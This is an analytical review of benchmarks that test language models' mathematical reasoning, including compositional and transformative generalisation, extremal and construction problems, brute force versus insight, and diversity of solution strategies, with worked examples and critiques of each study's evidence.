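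Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens familiar methods, does little to help a model combine them, and almost never leads it to a new one. The model improved on one transformative task, but it kept its old approach and solved only the variants where that approach still worked.

### Do the results support that conclusion?

The compositional result is weaker than it looks. With 20 to 50 test problems, a gain of under 6 points is at most three problems, and Sun and colleagues give no error bars. They also do not compare the combined scores with the scores predicted by multiplying the model's scores on the separate skills. In the setting that gained 15 points, which combines polygon rotation with letter patterns, the separate scores after training were 69% and 16%. Their product is 11%, and the model solved 20% of the combined problems. The product is only a rough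 guide because the combined problems do not contain the training problems as steps, but the low score on letter patterns alone could explain a low combined score.

There is some evidence that the choice of training skills matters. When Sun and colleagues replaced both skills in this setting with less relevant ones, the 15-point gain became a 3-point loss. In the other setting that had improved, the same change turned a 7.5-point gain into an 18-point loss.

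Some transformative problems test knowledge as much as flexibility. One asks for a solution of *x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0. The method used in training is to try fractions suggested by the coefficients, but none of them solves this equation. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns the equation into *t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in *t*⁵ and gives *x* = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5). Few people would think of this substitution unless they had seen it before, so a model that fails here may have abandoned the old method but not known the substitution.

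Other transformative problems hardly require a new method. One asks for the rank (the number of independent rows) of a square matrix of 1s and 0s arranged like a chessboard. The matrix has only two different rows, so row elimination, the method used in training, finishes almost at once. The model solved 70% of these problems before training and 40% afterwards. This drop is the best sign in OMEGA that training on one method can hinder a model, though general damage from the training could also explain it.

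Models may also fail on large instances because they skip much of the calculation. Sun and colleagues had o4-mini label the steps in DeepSeek-R1's wrong solutions to matrix-rank problems. Calculation fell from about 65% of the text at the lowest complexity to less than 40% at the highest, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those on the easy problems. DeepSeek-R1 thus seems to have skipped much of the work, so these failures do not show that it lacked the method. In about 38% of its wrong answers to the simplest problems, it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

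Even a solver that carries out every step will fail more often as the number of steps grows. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 20-step solution succeeds 82% of the time and a 200-step solution 13% of the time. Dziri argues that the models had not fully learned the methods, because accuracy could drop from 80% to nearly zero with two or three more reasoning steps. Occasional slips would not cause so steep a drop unless each added "step" involved many calculations, as an extra row in a matrix does. Letting the models run code would help show whether they had learned the methods, since a model that writes a correct program for a large instance has learned the method.

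### Later results

Two studies from 2026 tested a newer small model, OLMo3-7B, on OMEGA. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained the model further on logic puzzles only, with no mathematics. They first trained it to imitate worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right.

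On transformative problems, the score rose from 31% to 43% after imitation. Ordinary reinforcement learning left it at 42%, and a version with a bonus for unusual correct solutions reached 45%. Compositional scores rose 12 points after imitation, did not rise with ordinary reinforcement learning, and rose 4 more points with the bonus. These results are consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning alone adds little, but they show that other training can raise both scores.

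The transformative test is also less informative than its size suggests. Of the 100 problems, 34 went unsolved by every version of the model, and Maniparambil and colleagues found only 24 on which reinforcement learning could make a difference. A change of one to three points therefore represents one to three problems. With 32 attempts, some correct answers may be guesses, especially when the answer is a small whole number.

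The other study, *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), suggests that the variety of worked solutions used in training matters. One copy of OLMo3-7B was trained on 50,000 solutions with varied strategies and another on 50,000 with similar ones. After the same reinforcement learning, the first copy solved 45.4% of 500 new compositional and transformative problems within 64 attempts, and the second solved 39.4%. Both copies had practised on other problems of these kinds, so the experiment does not test whether a model finds a new method unaided.

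Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that reinforcement learning handled new combinations better than imitation did, because models trained by imitation tended to overfit the combinations they had seen most often. This is compatible with OMEGA, where Sun and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning can work better than imitation and still add little to what the model could already do.

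The leading models of 2026 are unlikely to have a general inability to combine methods. The best of them write nearly perfect solutions to the USA Math Olympiad, where a full proof usually has to combine several ideas. But olympiad proofs are fairly short, so these results do not show that the models would stay accurate on OMEGA's largest instances or through a long chain of contest problems.

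## What do extremal and construction problems test?

The word "extremal" can describe an argument or a problem, and skill with one is weak evidence of skill with the other. An extremal *argument* uses a smallest or largest object to prove something, as in Kelly's proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. In an extremal *problem*, the solver has to find a maximum or minimum, by any method. Benchmarks that use the label mostly contain extremal problems, so a high score does not show that a model can think of an extremal argument.

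A full solution to an extremal problem needs a bound and an example that attains it. For instance, a square matrix with at least three rows, zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else can have rank 3 but no lower.

- **Bound.** The first three rows and columns form a block with rows (0, *a*, *b*), (*c*, 0, *d*) and (*e*, *f*, 0). Its determinant is *ade* + *bcf*, which is positive, so these three rows are independent and the rank is at least 3.
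- **Example.** Put (*i* − *j*)² in row *i* and column *j*. This is zero on the diagonal and positive elsewhere. It equals *i*² − 2*ij* + *j*², so every row is a combination of (1, 1, 1, …), (1, 2, 3, …) and (1, 4, 9, …), and the rank is at most 3.

Finding the determinant doesn't help a solver find the squares, or vice versa. A designer can test whether a model finds the value 3, the bound, the example, or all three.

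### Finding only the value

Gao and Han (2025), in *Max It or Miss It*, tested only whether models can find the extreme value. They took 100 proof exercises from a Chinese olympiad book on inequalities and had Claude Opus 4.1 turn each into a question with a numerical answer. After checking the conversions by hand, they dropped seven problems in which no example reaches the extreme value. The remaining 93 form ExtremBench, with 62 minimum and 31 maximum problems.

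In one exercise, *a*, *b* and *c* are positive numbers that add up to 3, and the solver has to prove that 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* ≥ 3. A short proof uses the inequality *x* + 1/*x* ≥ 2, which holds for every positive *x* and can be rewritten as 1/*x* ≥ 2 − *x*. Adding the rewritten inequality for *a*, *b* and *c* gives 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* ≥ 6 − (*a* + *b* + *c*) = 3.

The converted question asks for the minimum of 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*. It doesn't reveal the answer, 3, but it no longer requires a proof, and anyone who sets all three variables to 1 gets the right answer. Here the conversion removes most of the difficulty of the reasoning, which Gao and Han believe it preserves.

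Setting the variables equal does not always give the right answer. If *a*, *b* and *c* are nonnegative and sum to 3, then *a*²*b* + *b*²*c* + *c*²*a* is 3 when they all equal 1, but reaches its maximum of 4 at *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 0. A designer who wants to grade by final answer could keep only problems where this shortcut fails.

Two GPT-OSS models scored above 90% on the 2025 AIME but only about 70% on ExtremBench. Small DeepSeek-R1 models did better on ExtremBench, scoring 50% to 60% compared with 30% to 40% on the AIME. Gao and Han conclude that solving extremal problems is a distinct ability. Guessing could explain part of the DeepSeek result, since a weak model can guess by setting the variables in an inequality equal but has no such shortcut on most AIME problems, though this would not explain why the GPT-OSS models did worse on ExtremBench.

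Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, marked the steps of each solution as well as the answer. Former olympiad medallists wrote 200 new test problems for their benchmark, IneqMath. In 96 of them, the solver finds the best constant in an inequality. In the other 104, the solver chooses the relation between two expressions, such as ≤ or ≥. One language-model judge marks the answer, and four others look for missing steps, unjustified rounding, miscalculations and conclusions based on a few special cases. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five judges.

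| Model | Right answer (%) | Right answer and sound steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 |

The model with the fewest correct answers in this table produced the most solutions with sound reasoning. Averaged over the models, 65% of solutions to best-constant problems relied on special cases, compared with 55% for other problems. The same shortcut solves the ExtremBench example.

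Some of the low scores come from a limit of 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer to only 7% of the problems in the main test, but with a higher limit in a later experiment on 40 of them, it produced fully sound solutions to 43%. A higher limit also raised o3's overall score to about 31%, while o1 stayed at 8%. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

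### Asking for the object

A designer can make guessing much harder by asking for the example instead of the value. For *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) read about 3,500 competition problems to find ones whose main difficulty is building an object that a program can check. Their benchmark had 126 problems until they dropped five. Of the remaining 121, thirty come from problems about a maximum or minimum.

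The problem about a table with a zero diagonal is one of the 121. The model might have to write out a 10 × 10 table of rank at most 3, and a program checks its size, entries and rank. The question gives the number 3, so the model does not have to find or prove the bound. Program-checked witnesses have this limitation in general. A program can confirm that a table has rank 3, but the table is no evidence that rank 2 is impossible.

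The value and the example can differ greatly in difficulty. In Problem 6 of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the numbers from 1 to *n*² fill an *n* × *n* board, one per cell. An uphill path starts at a cell whose number is smaller than all its neighbours' and moves to a neighbour with a larger number at each step. A starting cell on its own also counts as a path. Solvers must find the smallest possible number of uphill paths.

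For any two neighbouring cells, there is an uphill path that ends by stepping from the smaller to the larger. We can find one by walking downhill from the smaller cell until no neighbour is smaller, then reversing the walk and stepping to the larger cell. The board has 2*n*(*n* − 1) neighbouring pairs, and the cell containing 1 is a path on its own, so there are at least 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1 paths. A 2 × 2 board with 1 and 2 above 3 and 4 has exactly five, which matches the formula. Finding a board with exactly this many paths for each *n* is much harder. Balunović and colleagues point out that another benchmark accepts the formula as the answer, while theirs requires the board.

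Unlike a guessed value, a guessed witness can also prove that an object exists. If a solver sees a pattern in small boards, extends it to a large one and the program accepts the result, then that board exists, however the solver found it. But the check covers only that size, so Balunović and colleagues made 455 versions of their problems by changing the parameters. They reported both average accuracy and the share of problems for which a model solved every version.

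The best model in the original tests, o3-mini, averaged 60.5% and solved every version of 41.3% of the problems. Each problem has just under four versions on average, so if success on each version were independent, o3-mini would have solved every version of only about 15% of the problems. Its successes were therefore concentrated in particular problems, as one would expect if it often had a general construction. But about a third of its average score came from problems it solved for some parameters but not others. In a September 2025 update, GPT-5 averaged 82.0%.

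Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 9.9% when Balunović and colleagues told it to write a brute-force program, and 18.2% when they encouraged it to solve small cases by brute force and generalise from them. They kept the problems it solved by the second method because they regard finding a pattern as reasoning.

### A bound and a construction in one problem

Solving Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO requires both halves, and both are hard. The task is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

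An obvious idea is to leave the diagonal uncovered. Each row then needs one tile on each side of its gap, except for the first and last rows, which need only one tile. That makes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4048 tiles, and no other way of tiling around the diagonal uses fewer. On a 4 × 4 grid, the same idea takes six tiles, but five are enough. In this arrangement, each letter marks one tile and the dashes are uncovered squares:

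| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | – | B | B |
| Row 2 | A | E | E | – |
| Row 3 | – | E | E | C |
| Row 4 | D | D | – | C |

A larger version of this pinwheel works for 2025, which is 45². It has 44² = 1936 square tiles of side 45 and 4 × 44 = 176 smaller rectangles around the edge, for a total of 2112 tiles.

The lower bound has to hold for every arrangement of gaps. In the small grid, the gaps in successive rows are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3. Let *p* and *q* be the lengths of the longest increasing and longest decreasing subsequences of these column numbers. Both lengths are 2 in this example, where 2, 4 is increasing and 4, 1 is decreasing. One can show that an *n* × *n* grid always needs at least *n* + *p* + *q* − 3 tiles. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres gives *pq* ≥ *n*, so *p* + *q* is at least 2√*n*. For *n* = 2025, the bound is 2025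 + 90 − 3 = 2112.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) includes an attempt by SU-01, a model trained for olympiad problems, that earned 0 out of 7 points. The attempt relied on the false claim that every arrangement can be reduced to the case with the gaps on the diagonal by reordering the columns and carrying the tiles along. In the small grid, this puts the columns in the order 2, 4, 1, 3. The square tile E covers columns 2 and 3, which end up at opposite edges, so E is no longer a rectangle.

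Grading schemes differ on which first steps earn credit. *QED-Nano* (2026) reports that one scheme gives a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, while MathArena's scheme gives none because the step is too easy. This restatement was the only step that the small model described in the paper got right.

In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, and no model got any credit for Problem 6. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that failing one "brutal" problem rules out only extremely rapid progress. A single problem also cannot show whether models had more trouble with the bound or the construction.

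A system from May 2026 has since earned credit on Problem 6. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used several copies of GPT-5.5 to plan, solve, check and supervise. Over four attempts at the 2025 IMO, it averaged 88.69%, or 149 of 168 points. The other five problems are worth at most 140 points over four attempts, so at least nine points came from Problem 6. However, solutions had been public since the previous summer, and GPT-5.5 may have seen them in training.

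Wu and colleagues also describe how a poor construction can lead to a false bound. One problem about shapes made of unit squares asks for the largest constant *k* for which a certain inequality always holds. GPT-5.5 found a family of shapes that suggested *k* = 3/4, then tried to prove that no shape forces a lower value, but a denser pattern shows that the answer is 1/2. On its own, GPT-5.5 was right in one of eight attempts. The larger system made the same mistake at first and tried three times to repair the proof. Its supervisor, which had a record of these failures, then concluded that the bound was false and sent the solver back to look for other shapes.

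Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to achieve a perfect score at an IMO. This result covers only the 2026 problems, but it makes it unlikely that models are generally unable to solve the hardest olympiad problems.

### Grading the proof and the witness

*ComBench*, from June 2026, has 100 olympiad combinatorics problems. Half require only a proof, and the rest also require a witness in a fixed format, which a program checks.

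One of these problems is about *n*² stations at different heights on a mountain. Two companies run *k* cable cars each, and every car goes from one station to a higher one. Within a company, no two cars share a start or a finish, and a car that starts higher also finishes higher. How large must *k* be to guarantee that both companies link the same two stations, directly or through several cars?

With nine stations, six cars per company are not enough to guarantee a pair linked by both companies. Suppose the stations are numbered 1 to 9 and placed in a 3 × 3 table, row by row. One company runs along the rows (1 to 2 to 3, and so on) and the other down the columns (1 to 4 to 7, and so on). No two stations share both a row and a column, so no pair is linked by both companies.

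Seven cars per company are enough, because a company with seven cars joins the nine stations into two chains, one of which must contain at least five stations. The other company also has only two chains, so at least two of those five stations lie on the same chain, and both companies link those two. For *n*² stations, the answer is *n*² − *n* + 1. The witness in *ComBench* is an arrangement for 1,089 stations with 1,056 cars per company, which a model can write as a short rule.

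A language model grades the proof as 0 (no progress), 1 (minimal progress), 6 (nearly complete) or 7 (complete). If the program rejects the witness, a 7 becomes a 6 and a 6 becomes a 1, while lower scores stay the same. The drop from 6 to 1 is larger because the gap in a nearly complete proof is often in the construction. On the uphill-path problem, for example, GPT-5.5 proved the bound but relied on a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" that it never specified. The grader gave the proof 6 points, which fell to 1 when the model failed to produce a valid board. On another problem, GPT-5.5 fully proved that a domino tiling exists but lost one point because it did not produce a valid example.

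The table gives the four best models' scores in per cent. The first three score columns and the combined score are averages over four attempts at each problem, while the last column uses only the best of the four attempts.

| Model | Proof-only problems | Witness problems: proof | Witness problems: witness accepted | Witness problems: combined | Witness problems: combined, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
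| GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 64.5 | 78.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 43.5 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.8 | 56.1 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 67.7 |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall average, 65.4%. Kimi-K2.6 scored far below it on the proof-only problems but above it on the witness problems when only the best of four attempts counted. *ComBench* takes this as evidence that writing proofs and constructing objects are distinct abilities.

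The evidence is weak. Kimi-K2.6 led on only one measure, and its 6-point lead there amounts to three of the 50 problems. Its witnesses passed exactly as often as GPT-5.5's, and its average combined score was lower.

The table also suggests another explanation for the narrower gap. Kimi-K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 by 18.9 points on the proof-only problems but by 6.0 points on the proofs of the witness problems, before any witness counted. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from differences between the two sets of problems. One difference may be that the witness instructions reveal part of the answer. In the cable-car problem, the model sees the original question together with the witness task, which includes the fact that each company has 1,056 cars. Since 1,056 = 33² − 33, this nearly reveals the answer. It would be cleaner to grade the proof before showing the model the witness task.

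*ComBench* also sorts its problems into five categories:

| Category | Problems | Of these, with a witness | Average of ten models (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal problems | 35 | 28 | 34.1 | 69.5 |
| Existence and construction | 24 | 7 | 22.9 | 48.1 |
| Operations and strategies | 23 | 7 | 31.6 | 65.5 |
| Graph theory | 11 | 5 | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| Counting | 7 | 3 | 59.4 | 94.4 |

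Existence and construction is clearly the hardest category for these models. *ComBench* attributes this partly to models' trouble turning an argument into a complete witness, but 17 of the 24 problems in this category do not ask for a witness. Most of the extremal problems do, yet models score higher on them. The categories also overlap. The cable-car problem, for example, counts as graph theory even though it asks for a smallest number. Sampling error is large in the smaller categories.

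The error analysis covers every proof without full marks. The main fault was a missing central idea in 41.2% of these proofs and a wrong target, such as an incorrect maximum, in another 20.0%. Missing or unreadable proofs made up 11.0%, more than half of them from SU-01. False lemmas accounted for 9.8%, faulty inductions for 6.9%, unjustified leaps for 4.9% and missed cases for 3.9%. GPT-5.5, the strongest of these models, had a higher share of proofs with a missing idea, at 85 of 174. It more often failed to find an approach than made a mistake in carrying one out.

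These figures depend on the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the models tested. Human reviewers checked 50 of its grades, accepting 45, calling four borderline and rejecting one. Only five of the 50 grades were for Gemini's own proofs, too few to rule out bias toward them.

### Objects that a search cannot find

The supply of Olympiad constructions is limited, and many are already public. In *ALPS*, Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) wanted problems whose answers must be original and verifiable by computer, a combination they call valid creativity. Their program generates new equations, or *laws*, about an operation ∘ that combines two elements of a set into one. A familiar law is *x* ∘ *y* = *y* ∘ *x*.

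A set with one element satisfies every law, so the question is whether a larger set can. For each law in ALPS, a computer has proved that no larger finite set satisfies it. The model has to decide whether the law forces all elements to be equal or holds on some infinite set, and prove its answer.

It cannot write out an infinite set, so it submits a short list of equations that describe the operation. A program then has to prove two things, that the equations imply the law and that they allow at least two different elements. For the simple law *x* ∘ (*y* ∘ *y*) = *x*, the single equation *u* ∘ *v* = *u* passes both checks. It describes an operation that always returns its first input, which satisfies the law on a set of any size. (The real problems exclude laws like this one, which have finite solutions.)

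On one of the real laws, o4-mini submitted

*y* ∘ (*x* ∘ *y*) = *x* and *x* ∘ (*z* ∘ *y*) = *x* ∘ *y*.

These equations imply the law but are too strong, because they force the set to have only one element. For any element *t*, the first equation gives *t* = *y* ∘ (*t* ∘ *y*), and the second turns the right-hand side into *y* ∘ *y*, so every element equals *y* ∘ *y*.

o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each tried 25 laws, with up to three submissions per law and feedback after each. None produced a valid construction. Of o3's 25 final submissions, 23 were too strong in this way, and the other two allowed different elements but did not imply the law.

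Xie and colleagues drew the 25 laws from 4,027 that eight configurations of automatic provers had failed to settle, so nobody knows which of the 25 hold on an infinite set. If a law forces all elements to be equal, no valid construction exists. The score of zero therefore shows that the three models, all from 2025, did not solve problems that the provers could not settle either, but it does not show how often the models miss a construction that exists.

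The screening produced a better set for that purpose, 262 laws for which provers had already found an infinite example. Each of these laws therefore has a construction for a model to find, although they may be easy for software, since the provers typically needed only a tenth of a second.

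## Does a model solve the problem by the intended strategy?

A problem that seems made for one strategy can often be solved by another. In a problem from the 2022 AMC 10B, *S* is a set of whole numbers from 1 to 25 in which no member is the sum of two others or twice another. The task is to find the largest number of members *S* can have.

The answer is 13. The thirteen odd numbers work because two odd numbers have an even sum. Yang and colleagues give three proofs that no larger set works.

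The first uses the largest member, *M*, and pairs 1 with *M* − 1, 2 with *M* − 2, and so on. Each pair adds up to *M*, so *S* contains at most one number from each pair, and it cannot contain *M*/2. *S* therefore has at most 12 members below *M*, or 13 in all.

The second uses the pigeonhole principle. Suppose *S* has 14 members, and let *a* be the smallest. Adding *a* to each member gives 14 sums, none of them in *S*. The members and sums are 28 different integers from *a* to *a* + 25, but that range contains only 26.

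The third splits the numbers from *a* to 25 into *a* chains, each rising in steps of *a*. Neighbours in a chain differ by *a*, so *S* cannot contain both, and a chain of *L* numbers contributes at most (*L* + 1)/2 members. The chains contain 26 − *a* numbers altogether, so adding these bounds over all *a* chains shows that *S* has at most (26 − *a* + *a*)/2 = 13 members.

A benchmark that listed this problem under "pigeonhole" would give credit for all three proofs, though only one uses the principle. "Extremal" would be a safer label because each proof starts from the largest or smallest member.

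### Insight or brute force

Han and colleagues compared models' solutions with human solutions to puzzles from the website Braingle. They started with the 250 mathematical and 250 logical puzzles that users had rated hardest. College students from a mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, which left 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles.

OpenAI's o3 then divided the human solutions into steps. It labelled a step creative if it used an insight that made the problem much easier, and rudimentary if it was routine work such as calculation or trial and error. The mathematical solutions averaged 2.0 creative and 4.4 rudimentary steps, and the logical solutions averaged 2.4 and 6.2.

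These labels depend heavily on the labeller. One puzzle asks for an arrangement of the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 and 9 that is prime both forwards and backwards, and in which any two neighbouring digits also form a prime in both directions. A 9 can only be next to a 7, because 91, 39 and 99 are not prime. Both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 labelled this observation creative. R1 also gave that label to crossing out primes whose reversals are not prime and to stating the final answer. In total, R1 counted four creative steps and o3 counted two.

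The same difference appeared across 28 human solutions to the hardest mathematical puzzles. Both models found an average of 7.8 steps per solution, but o3 labeled 2.1 of them creative and R1 labeled 3.9. Comparisons that use one model's labels throughout are therefore safer. By either model's count, o3's own solutions had slightly fewer creative steps than the human ones.

Han and colleagues also had o3 judge whether each solution used brute force. The table shows the percentage of puzzles for which only the model's solution, or only the human solution, used brute force.

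| Model | Mathematical: only model | Mathematical: only human | Logical: only model | Logical: only human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 15.9 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.2 | 3.6 | 32.4 | 3.6 |

Han and colleagues conclude that models frequently fall back on exhaustive search. That describes DeepSeek-V3 well, since it used brute force on about 40% of the puzzles in each set, but it is less true of o3. Counting puzzles where both o3's solution and the human one used brute force, o3 used it on 13.0% of the mathematical puzzles and people on 11.0%. The gap was wider on the logical puzzles, at 17.9% against 8.5%. The human solutions are also finished write-ups, so people may have found some answers by trial and error before tidying up the argument.

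A stricter prompt included a warning that brute force, guessing and unnecessary code would earn no credit. With this prompt, o3's share of brute-force solutions to the mathematical puzzles fell from 13.0% to 6.3%, while its accuracy stayed at 79.6%. This suggests that o3 often had another method available.

One example is a puzzle about Sandy and Sue, who each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain amount, they would have equal sums. If Sandy gave Sue that amount instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's sum to the end gives Sandy's sum.

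The two statements about gifts imply that Sandy's and Sue's sums are in the ratio 5 to 7. With the ordinary prompt, o3 found this ratio and then wrote that "a direct check" gives $384,615 for Sandy and $538,461 for Sue. Han and colleagues take "a direct check" to mean that o3 tried every possible value. The ratio alone leaves about 143,000 possible values.

With the stricter prompt, o3 expressed the moved digit in algebra. If Sue's sum has *n* digits, starting with *d* and continuing with *R*, then Sue has *d* × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + *R* dollars and Sandy has 10*R* + *d*. The ratio gives

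65*R* = *d*(5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7).

The left-hand side is a multiple of 5. For any sum of two or more digits, the bracket ends in 3, so *d* must be 5, and *R* = (5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7)/13. Among lengths up to six digits, only *n* = 6 makes *R* a whole number, 38,461. This solution still involves testing several lengths, so insight and brute force differ partly in degree.

In such cases the judge has little evidence of how the model found the answer. "A direct check" could describe a long search, but o3 might also have recognised the repeating decimals 5/13 = 0.384615… and 7/13 = 0.538461…. OpenAI does not publish the model's full reasoning trace, so a reader cannot tell which happened. A model told that brute force earns no credit might also search just as before and then write up a neater argument.

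### What hints change

Every puzzle also has a hint, either from the website or from the students. The table shows accuracy and the share of brute-force solutions, in per cent, with the ordinary prompt and with one that includes the hint.

| Model and puzzles | Accuracy | Accuracy with hint | Brute force | Brute force with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, mathematical | 79.6 | 82.8 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
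| o3, logical | 68.4 | 70.0 | 17.9 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematical | 66.8 | 72.4 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, logical | 44.6 | 49.4 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, mathematical | 58.0 | 56.0 | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, logical | 37.8 | 41.6 | 38.8 | 34.8 |

If models failed mainly because they lacked one idea, a good hint should help a lot, as it helped Gick and Holyoak's students. The gains here are modest, and on the 50 hardest mathematical puzzles o3 scored 66% with or without a hint. Either the hints seldom supplied the missing idea, or the models had other difficulties. On the logical puzzles, hints nearly halved o3's use of brute force but raised its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

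Sometimes the useful information is already in the puzzle. One puzzle gives several clues to a six-digit number, the longest of which is about the sum of the number and five rearrangements of its digits, each described separately. These six numbers are the rotations of the original, so each digit appears once in every place and the sum is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution starts from this fact and quickly narrows down the possibilities.

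The model o3 used the clue only as a final test. It wrote out all six rotations of the candidate 416723 and added them to get 2,555,553, rather than calculating 111,111 × 23. Han and colleagues suggest that o3 used the clue last because the clue's description was so long.

### Asking for several strategies

Yang and colleagues collected human solutions to their 80 contest problems, including the cube-tower problem, from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. They grouped the solutions to each problem by strategy, for a total of 217 strategies, or about 2.7 per problem.

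Four models then answered each problem twice, once with a single solution and once with as many distinct strategies as they could offer. In the second case, Yang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one strategy reached the right answer.

| Model | Accuracy, one solution (%) | Accuracy, several strategies (%) | Distinct valid strategies | Of these, among the 217 human ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
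| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8 | 96.2 | 152 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2 | 97.5 | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 86.2 | 110 | 100 |

The four models differ far more in how many strategies they find than in how accurate their single solutions are. Together they found 38 of the 53 human strategies in geometry, their worst subject, and 36 of 37 in algebra, their best.

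Yang and colleagues emphasise that every model found fewer strategies than the 217 in the human reference set. However, a whole community produced that set, and few individuals could list all of it. Each model answered only once. Together, the four models found 175 of the human strategies and 50 valid ones outside the set, for a total of 225, slightly more than the human set contains.

Most of the 50 additional strategies are for problems in combinatorics and probability. They are new only compared with the solutions collected from the website. In one of these problems, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step right or left after each of eight coin tosses, and the task is to find the probability that it reaches 4 at some point. The human solutions split the paths into cases or count them step by step. Gemini used the reflection principle, a standard tool in probability.

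If a path reaches 4 but ends below it, reversing every step after it first reaches 4 gives a path that ends above 4. Each path that ends above 4 comes from exactly one such path, so the two groups are the same size. There are 28 paths that end at 4 and 9 that end above it, so 28 + 2 × 9 = 46 of the 256 paths reach 4, and the probability is 23/128.

A single list also understates what a model can produce. Yang and colleagues repeated the request twice for 20 problems with 55 human strategies between them. DeepSeek's total rose from 28 to 38, GPT-5.4's from 28 to 35, Claude's from 25 to 30 and Gemini's from 35 to 39.

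The counts also depend on how finely the coders divide the strategies. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and a smaller Gemini model, labelled 924 solutions, and people settled 184 disagreements. Human coders checked a sample of the solutions on which the two models agreed and chose the same strategy 84.7% of the time.

The problem about the set *S* shows why coders disagree. One labelling model called Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain proof new, while the other grouped it with the pigeonhole proof. The human coders decided it was new, partly because it seemed more creative. But all three proofs compare *S* with a shifted or reflected copy that shares no members with it, so a coder could reasonably count them as one strategy.

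### Does a list of strategies show flexibility?

A flexible solver changes strategy when the first one fails or takes too long. Listing several strategies on request does not require this, because after the first solution the solver has an answer to work toward. A model may also reproduce the alternatives from its training data, since Art of Problem Solving often publishes several solutions to a problem on one page.

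The list shows that the model can describe several methods that work, and a solver needs alternatives to be able to switch methods. But a model could list both the bijection and casework for the cube towers and still apply the bijection when two cubes are left over. A test of flexibility would have to include such a case and check whether the model detects that its first method fails.

Asking for several solutions can also interfere with solving a problem. Claude solved eight problems only when asked for one solution, and one problem only when asked for several. The other three models showed no clear difference.

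### Variety without being asked

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, measured how much a model's solutions vary when nobody asks for variety. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 contest problems with known final answers, and the models must write out a complete solution. For the measure of variety, the researchers used 119 problems that people had solved in at least three ways. (Three of them also created *BrokenMath*, the benchmark of false statements.)

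Each model solves each problem four times. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, removes incorrect and incomplete solutions, summarises the technique in each remaining one, and groups similar techniques. The diversity score is the *entropy* of these groups,

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the model's correct solutions in group *j*. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If all four solutions use the same technique, the only share is 1 and *H* = 0. If three use one technique and the fourth uses another, then

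*H* = −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits.

An even split between two techniques gives 1 bit, and four different techniques give 2 bits.

The 13 main models averaged between 0.17 and 0.41 for diversity, less than the score for a single 3–1 split. The averages are low partly because a model with only one correct solution scores 0, however varied its failed attempts were. Accuracy and diversity were not closely related. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93.4% of all the problems but averaged only 0.25 for diversity, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 47.9% and averaged 0.41. Low diversity is not necessarily a fault, since a solver that has found a good method has little reason to try another.

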